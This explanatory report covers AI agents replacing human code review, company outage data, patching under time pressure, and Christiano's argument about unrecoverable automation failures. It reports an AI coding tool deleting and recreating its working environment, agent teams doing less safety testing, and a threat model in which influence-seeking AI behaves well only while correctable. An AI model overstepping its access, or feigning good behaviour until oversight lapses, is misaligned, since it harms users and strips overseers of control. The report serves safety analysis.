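If those correlations applied to the example at the start, the human would miss about half of the defects that got past the first AI, and the second AI would miss about three-quarters. The human would still be the better second checker, but the first AI and the human together would miss about 2.5% of defects instead of 0.5%. Detecting synthetic images is very different from reviewing code or medical scans, so a company would have to measure how often its own checkers miss the same defects.

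### Agents that check less in a team

Even checkers with independent errors can weaken each other if each relies on the others. Suppose two checkers each miss 5% of defects when working alone but 15% when they know that someone else is checking. If their errors remain independent, together they miss 2.25% of defects instead of 0.25%.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a similar effect among AI agents. They compared one agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide how to balance safety against cost.

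Programs built by teams of agents caught fewer cases than programs built by a single agent. The share of cases caught fell by 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and by about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A model's behaviour in one kind of team is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

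In the sepsis task, teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, found fewer harmful results and were less likely to fix the ones they found. Team members tended to keep to their own part of the work. Averaged across models, single agents had a 24-point advantage, which fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

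This explanation is plausible but less certain than the gap itself. Another Claude model had each program's results when it classified the agents' behaviour. It had to support its classifications with quotations, but the results could still have affected which behaviours it identified. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

The researchers then tried to improve the teams. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Other changes worked better in the sepsis task:

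| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Team with a group chat | 13 points more (could be chance) |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points more |
| Single agent | 24 points more |
| Team with one agent in charge of safety | 26 points more |
| Team with both a specification and a safety lead | 32 points more |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. The specification hardly affected how often agents tested the program, but it seemed to make their decisions more cautious. The combination was also the most reliable in the news task, although it only partly closed the gap for one model.

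Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other models may respond differently. A safety lead also cannot make the agents' errors independent. If all nine run on the same model, the lead may test the whole program carefully and still miss a fault that the other eight missed.

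## Company reports on AI agents and the loss of human review

Software companies are giving up a second human check faster than airlines, railways or hospitals have. Until recently, many software companies required a colleague to read every change to a program before it took effect. AI agents now write much of the code, and at some companies another AI approves it without anyone reading it. Most of the evidence on the results comes from these companies or from firms that sell them tools, so it matters who benefits from each figure.

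### What code review was for

A programmer usually proposes a change in a pull request, a package of edits that a colleague can comment on, reject or approve. Approved edits merge into the shared code. Beck's *Party of One for Code Review!* traces the practice to the formal inspections, with checklists and assigned roles, that Michael Fagan described in an IBM journal in 1976. Hardly anyone had the patience for these inspections, but a looser version spread, especially in open-source projects, where people had to judge code from strangers.

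Reviewers were meant to catch errors, but they also learned how the program worked, so more than one person could repair it. Holkeri (2026) adds in *Should humans still review all your code?* that a reviewer who approved a change shared responsibility for it. Senior engineers could also use review to object to a design that worked but would cause trouble later.

Human review also slowed changes down, although this was rarely a stated purpose. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that changes to one large codebase at the web-hosting company used to wait an average of 29 hours between being ready for review and merging. A delay like that gives the author time to notice a mistake.

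Code review depended on human speed more than most aircraft separation standards did. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, so reviewers kept up without anyone planning for it. Agents write code much faster than anyone can read it.

### The case for dropping it

The most practical argument is volume. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the company's code output per engineer grew by 200% in a year. Holkeri, whose employer Swarmia sells software for measuring engineering teams, found that the typical code change roughly doubled in length between early 2025 and early 2026 across more than 1,450 organisations. If reviewers can read 100 changes a week and agents produce 120, the backlog of unread changes passes 1,000 within a year. A company in that position has to slow down,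 review fewer changes or read them less carefully.

Many reviews were already cursory. Vercel found that people had approved over half of its changes without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Its conclusion that these reviews were "theater" goes too far, because a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may leave no comment, and five minutes may be enough to review a one-line change.

AI reviewers also find real problems. At Anthropic, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its AI reviewer. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, though that figure does not account for defects the reviewer missed. Anthropic sells the tool, but a person still decides whether to approve a change.

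Osmani describes a test in which an engineer ran four AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. They flagged 617 places in the code, and 93.4% of these were flagged by only one of the four. The small overlap is encouraging, given how often AI models share errors, but some of the flags may have been false alarms, and the count would not include defects that all four missed.

People may also stop checking changes themselves once an AI has reviewed them. In *The Pulse*, Orosz reports hearing from engineers that some colleagues now approve a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments. Human review then still delays the change but adds little independent checking.

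Teams can keep some functions of code review without anyone reading every line. *Nobody wants to review 1,000 lines of AI-generated code* (Kalache, 2026) describes a team that reviews a detailed plan and a working demonstration instead of the code. It also describes companies that make whoever merges a change responsible for it for the next 90 days, but this is less useful if that person does not understand the code well enough to fix it.

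### What happened to defects and outages

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* and Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* give figures from two other software companies. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) combines two years of data from 22,000 developers at many organisations.

| Source | Human review | Reported result | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | 58% of changes to one codebase merge without it | No reverts among 671 unreviewed changes | The AI agent that approves them |
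| Intercom | 19% of changes merge without it | 35% less downtime from faulty code changes | AI customer-service software |
| Honeycomb | Still in place, with about 2.5 times as many changes | Incidents up from 18.5 to 53 a quarter | Monitoring software |
| Faros | 31.3% more changes merge with no review by a person or an AI | Incidents per change up 242.7%, bugs per developer up 54% | Software for measuring engineering teams |

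Vercel uses an AI model to label each change as high or low risk. Changes to payments or security count as high risk and need a human reviewer, while changes to styling or documentation can merge without one. Engineers reverted 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that people still reviewed. Reverting a change means undoing it, usually because it caused a problem. At that rate, 671 unreviewed changes would produce 2.6 reverts on average, with a 7% chance of none. The data therefore show no sign that skipping review did harm, though engineers chose which changes to have reviewed and may have picked the harder ones.

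The experiment was too small to reveal rare disasters. If one in 10,000 unreviewed changes brought down the whole site, there would still be a 94% chance that none of the 671 did. Vercel merges over 400 changes a week to this codebase. If 58% of them skipped review, it would merge 10,000 unreviewed changes in about ten months, and on average one of them would bring down the site.

Reverts also miss damage that builds up slowly. Holkeri cites a Carnegie Mellon study of 807 software projects, in which adopting the AI code editor Cursor increased code complexity by about 41%. Added complexity rarely leads anyone to undo a particular change, but it makes the program harder to repair later.

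Intercom doubled its deployments while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%, so downtime per deployment fell by about two-thirds. This is a good result, but it covers the company's whole way of working, and AI approved only a fifth of the changes. Intercom also reports that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. This compares authors rather than reviewers, and people may have kept the harder tasks for themselves. Intercom's pilot of AI approval covered just over 100 changes, and none were reverted. By the 3/p rule, that excludes only a revert rate above about 3%.

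Honeycomb's figures are unflattering, which makes them more credible. It had 1.7 times as many incidents in the first quarter of 2026 as in a typical quarter of 2024, and 2.9 times as many in the second. It also made about 2.5 times as many changes, so the number of incidents per change was about 0.7 times the 2024 rate in the first quarter and 1.2 times in the second. Each change was roughly as safe as before, but by the second quarter staff had almost three times as many incidents to deal with. Honeycomb reports no lost databases or corrupted customer data, which it credits to barriers between parts of its system, limited access rights, and switches that can turn off a new feature immediately.

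The Faros figures are the most alarming and the hardest to interpret. The 31.3% increase in changes merged without review is relative, so if 10% of changes used to merge unreviewed, about 13% do now. The reported 243% rise in incidents per change doesn't fit the other figures. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merged changes per developer by 16.2%, which implies a rise of only 36% for teams of constant size. Faros required data from at least six companies for each measure, so different measures may describe different companies. It compared each team's periods of low and high AI use, without a comparison group that used no AI, and the changes had also become 51% larger.

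Faros found that well-run engineering organisations deteriorated as much as others, but Honeycomb thinks its practices protected it. Both could be right if good practices limit the damage from incidents without preventing them.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, the company reportedly lost 120,000 orders on 2 March, when customers saw wrong delivery times, and 6.3 million on 5 March. The 5 March outage lasted about six hours and kept customers from checking out.

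The dispute over AI's part began with the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, which quoted a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon engineers. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the newspaper, it also said that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Roytburg (2026) adds in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the reference to AI was deleted before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions of the note.

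Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. The company called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed its systems for letting one engineer's error spread too far. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

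These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The note covered a trend over several months, while Amazon's reply covered incidents within about a week. "AI-assisted" is also broader than "AI-written" because it can include a change that a person typed after bad advice from an AI. Calling that incident unrelated to AI is odd, although an outdated wiki could have misled an engineer without the AI.

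Amazon sells AI coding tools, which gives it a reason to play down their role in the outages. The newspaper relied on documents that its readers cannot check. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that the company has provided no data for an independent analysis, so AI's share of the outages remains unknown.

Internal documents also described a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, with extra approvals, more documentation and automated checks. This is compatible with Amazon's denial if the rules cover human-written and AI-written changes alike. The reset is a form of reversion. It makes sense to choose systems by how much damage they can do, because a faulty checkout page loses the same orders whether a person or an AI wrote it.

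The Financial Times reported that in December 2025 Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, which interrupted a cost calculator for cloud customers for 13 hours. Amazon said a person had configured the access controls wrongly, according to GeekWire. On either account, tighter access rights would have helped limit how far the error spread, and they do not require anyone to read the AI's code.

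### Less time to test security patches

A security patch is an update that fixes a flaw before attackers, or more attackers, can use it. Companies normally test a patch on a few machines first because it may break other software. The time spent testing is a safety margin against unforeseen problems of this kind, and an AI that finds flaws faster does not make them less likely.

*Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) quotes Nicole Perlroth, a former cybersecurity reporter, who says that people are finding flaws three times as fast as last year. She puts the average time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, which would mean that attackers usually start a week before a patch exists. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to using 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws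 exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update fully.

Suppose each patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage. A company that installs 100 a month has a 10% chance of at least one outage that month. With 300 patches, the chance is 26%. If hurried testing also doubles the risk of each patch, the chance rises to 45%.

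Less testing can still be the right choice. If another day of testing lowers the chance of an outage by 1 in 1,000 but raises the chance of a break-in by 1 in 5,000, the extra day is worthwhile only if a break-in would do less than five times as much damage as an outage. A break-in at a bank might do far more damage than that, in which case it would be better to skip the extra day.

In November 2026, several large organisations had outages within a week:

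| Date | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft's cloud office services | A bug in a fix from July |
| 13 November | Flight departures across the US | A routine change to an FAA system |
| 16 November | Services at several large banks | Security patches |
| 17 November | The internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Security patches |

The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that an attack had caused them. Roda adds in *When nobody checks the work* that nobody has connected the Microsoft and FAA failures to AI. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to patching. The evidence for what caused the banks' outages is weaker. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team blamed badly installed patches, and a news report based on three anonymous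 sources said bank executives had told Congress the same.

AI therefore contributed to the NSA and bank outages indirectly, by finding flaws that people then hurried to fix, so the outages are not evidence that unread AI-written code is dangerous. They do suggest how organisations with no shared software could get into trouble at about the same time, because they all face the same flood of patches. Steinhauer expects the flood to peak and then subside as companies fix the underlying problems.

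Longer testing would probably not have prevented Microsoft's outage. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) explains that the faulty fix ran worldwide for over three months and made servers lock up only under a certain type of load. Microsoft would have had to test that type of load to find the bug beforehand.

### Christiano's argument about failures without recovery

Microsoft's services came back after about a day, and US flights resumed after about four hours. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, argues that society could eventually become unable to recover from a correlated automation failure, meaning one in which many automated systems fail together. The argument has five steps:

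1. Companies and governments hand more and more work to AI systems because the systems are useful.
2. Training produces some systems that seek influence. These behave well as long as people can correct them, because good behaviour is how they gain influence.
3. Some systems fail visibly, and people fix those failures. They may understand the wider danger, but depending less on AI would be expensive.
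4. Dependence grows until people could no longer recover if many systems failed at once.
5. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then puts some systems in situations unlike their training. Their failures disrupt other systems, and influence-seeking systems no longer gain anything by cooperating.

The second step is the most speculative. A weaker version of the argument does not depend on it, because systems with no aims of their own can still share a fault and fail in the same crisis.

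In terms of time, the fourth step is that society cannot recover if restoring its systems takes longer than it can manage without them. The CRASH Clock roughly estimates how long satellites can go without steering before a collision. Nobody has a similar estimate for an economy that runs on AI, so Christiano's argument describes a point of no return without showing how near it is.

Buying AI from several suppliers protects a company against a bad update from one of them, but it helps less if leading models make the same mistakes or the suppliers depend on the same equipment. Hall (2026) recounts in *AI code quality* that in October 2025 a defect in Amazon's cloud automation erased the internet address of a database service in one region, and the disruption spread to other services. A company with four AI suppliers could lose all of them at once if all four ran on that cloud.

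Staged release, which gives a new version to a few users first, is a good defence against faults that show up in ordinary use. But it does not test a system under conditions that arise only later, such as Christiano's crisis or the load that triggered Microsoft's bug months after the fix. A system that behaved well only while people could correct it would also pass every stage.

Manual fallback addresses the fourth step most directly, because people who can do the work themselves do not need the machines back quickly. In software, this ability is probably shrinking. Honeycomb's codebase doubled in sixteen and a half months, while the previous doubling took nearly three years, and AI had a part in at least 53% of the lines added since the end of 2024. Engineers who have neither written nor read the code must learn it during the outage or ask an AI for help, if the AI itself has not failed.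 Honeycomb found that AI sometimes identified the cause quickly and sometimes misled engineers with a confident wrong answer.

The best-supported reply is that people correct systems after small failures, as Amazon did with its reset. Christiano anticipated this reply, arguing that if people fix small failures well, they may never experience a medium-sized one that persuades them to pay for stronger protection. The November outages count against that prediction, since they were large enough to alarm Congress but did no permanent damage. But corrections may not last. Amazon planned its reset for only 90 days, and by the law of stretched systems, a company may use the regained reliability to release changes faster. People also have to identify the right cause, and Amazon and the press disagreed about what it was.

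These replies make the fourth step avoidable, and nothing in the 2026 outages suggests that society has already reached it. The replies are weakest against a fault that stays hidden until a crisis, when suppliers, staff and repair tools may all be disrupted at the same time.

### Margins that cost little to keep

Staged release causes little inconvenience because most users can wait a few hours for a new feature. Suppose a site has a million users a day and gives a new version to 1% of them first. A fault that affects one user in 100 would cause about 100 failures in the first group, which is enough for staff to notice. Releasing to everyone at once would cause about 10,000. A fault that affects one user in 100,000 would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in the first group.

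Vercel also introduced its approving agent in stages. At first the agent only labelled changes, and staff spent about three weeks correcting its instructions before it was accurate enough. It then showed engineers its reasoning, and only then began approving changes. The three weeks of corrections are direct evidence that the first stage exposed errors while they were still harmless.

The evidence for waiting periods is weaker. After Vercel dropped mandatory review for low-risk changes, the busiest time for merging moved from 2–4 p.m. to 6–10 p.m. Holding non-urgent changes until the next morning would mean more staff were around if something broke, but none of these companies has published a test of whether this reduces outages. Even one night may be too long to hold a security patch when attackers are already trying to exploit the flaw.

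Rollback means returning a running service to its previous version. It is especially useful for code that nobody has read, because a fault can be removed without being understood. At Intercom, a merged change reaches users in 12 minutes on average, and its author is expected to watch it and be ready to roll it back. Vercel still needs about two rollbacks a week, so its staff get regular practice. But rollback cannot recover lost orders or deleted data without a separate backup, and rolling back a security patch reopens the flaw.

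Human review of high-impact changes takes more time, but companies can use the time they save on minor ones. At Vercel, each reviewer's load fell from 13 changes a week to about five. Large, high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 25, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised security concerns rose from 6% to 27%. The increase may have come from the extra time, or from the "high risk" label making reviewers more alert. People still approved about 12% of high-risk changes almost without looking. The only rollback linked to an incident involved a change that the AI had labelled high risk and a person had approved.

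This arrangement also depends on the AI sending the right changes to people. Vercel's model labels 92% of security changes as high risk, so about one in twelve could skip review. Fixed rules catch some of these by requiring human review of changes to certain files and of any change to 100 or more files. But when the model finds no evidence of risk, it labels the change low risk. Treating changes as high risk unless there is evidence that they are safe would protect better against unfamiliar dangers, but it would require more reviews.

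A new model could also change all these decisions at once. Stark describes a rule at Ona, another company that lets AI approve low-risk changes. Ona treats switching to a different AI model as a policy change, which the head of engineering must approve. This adds one decision per model, and the company could first run the new model alongside the old one without letting it approve anything.
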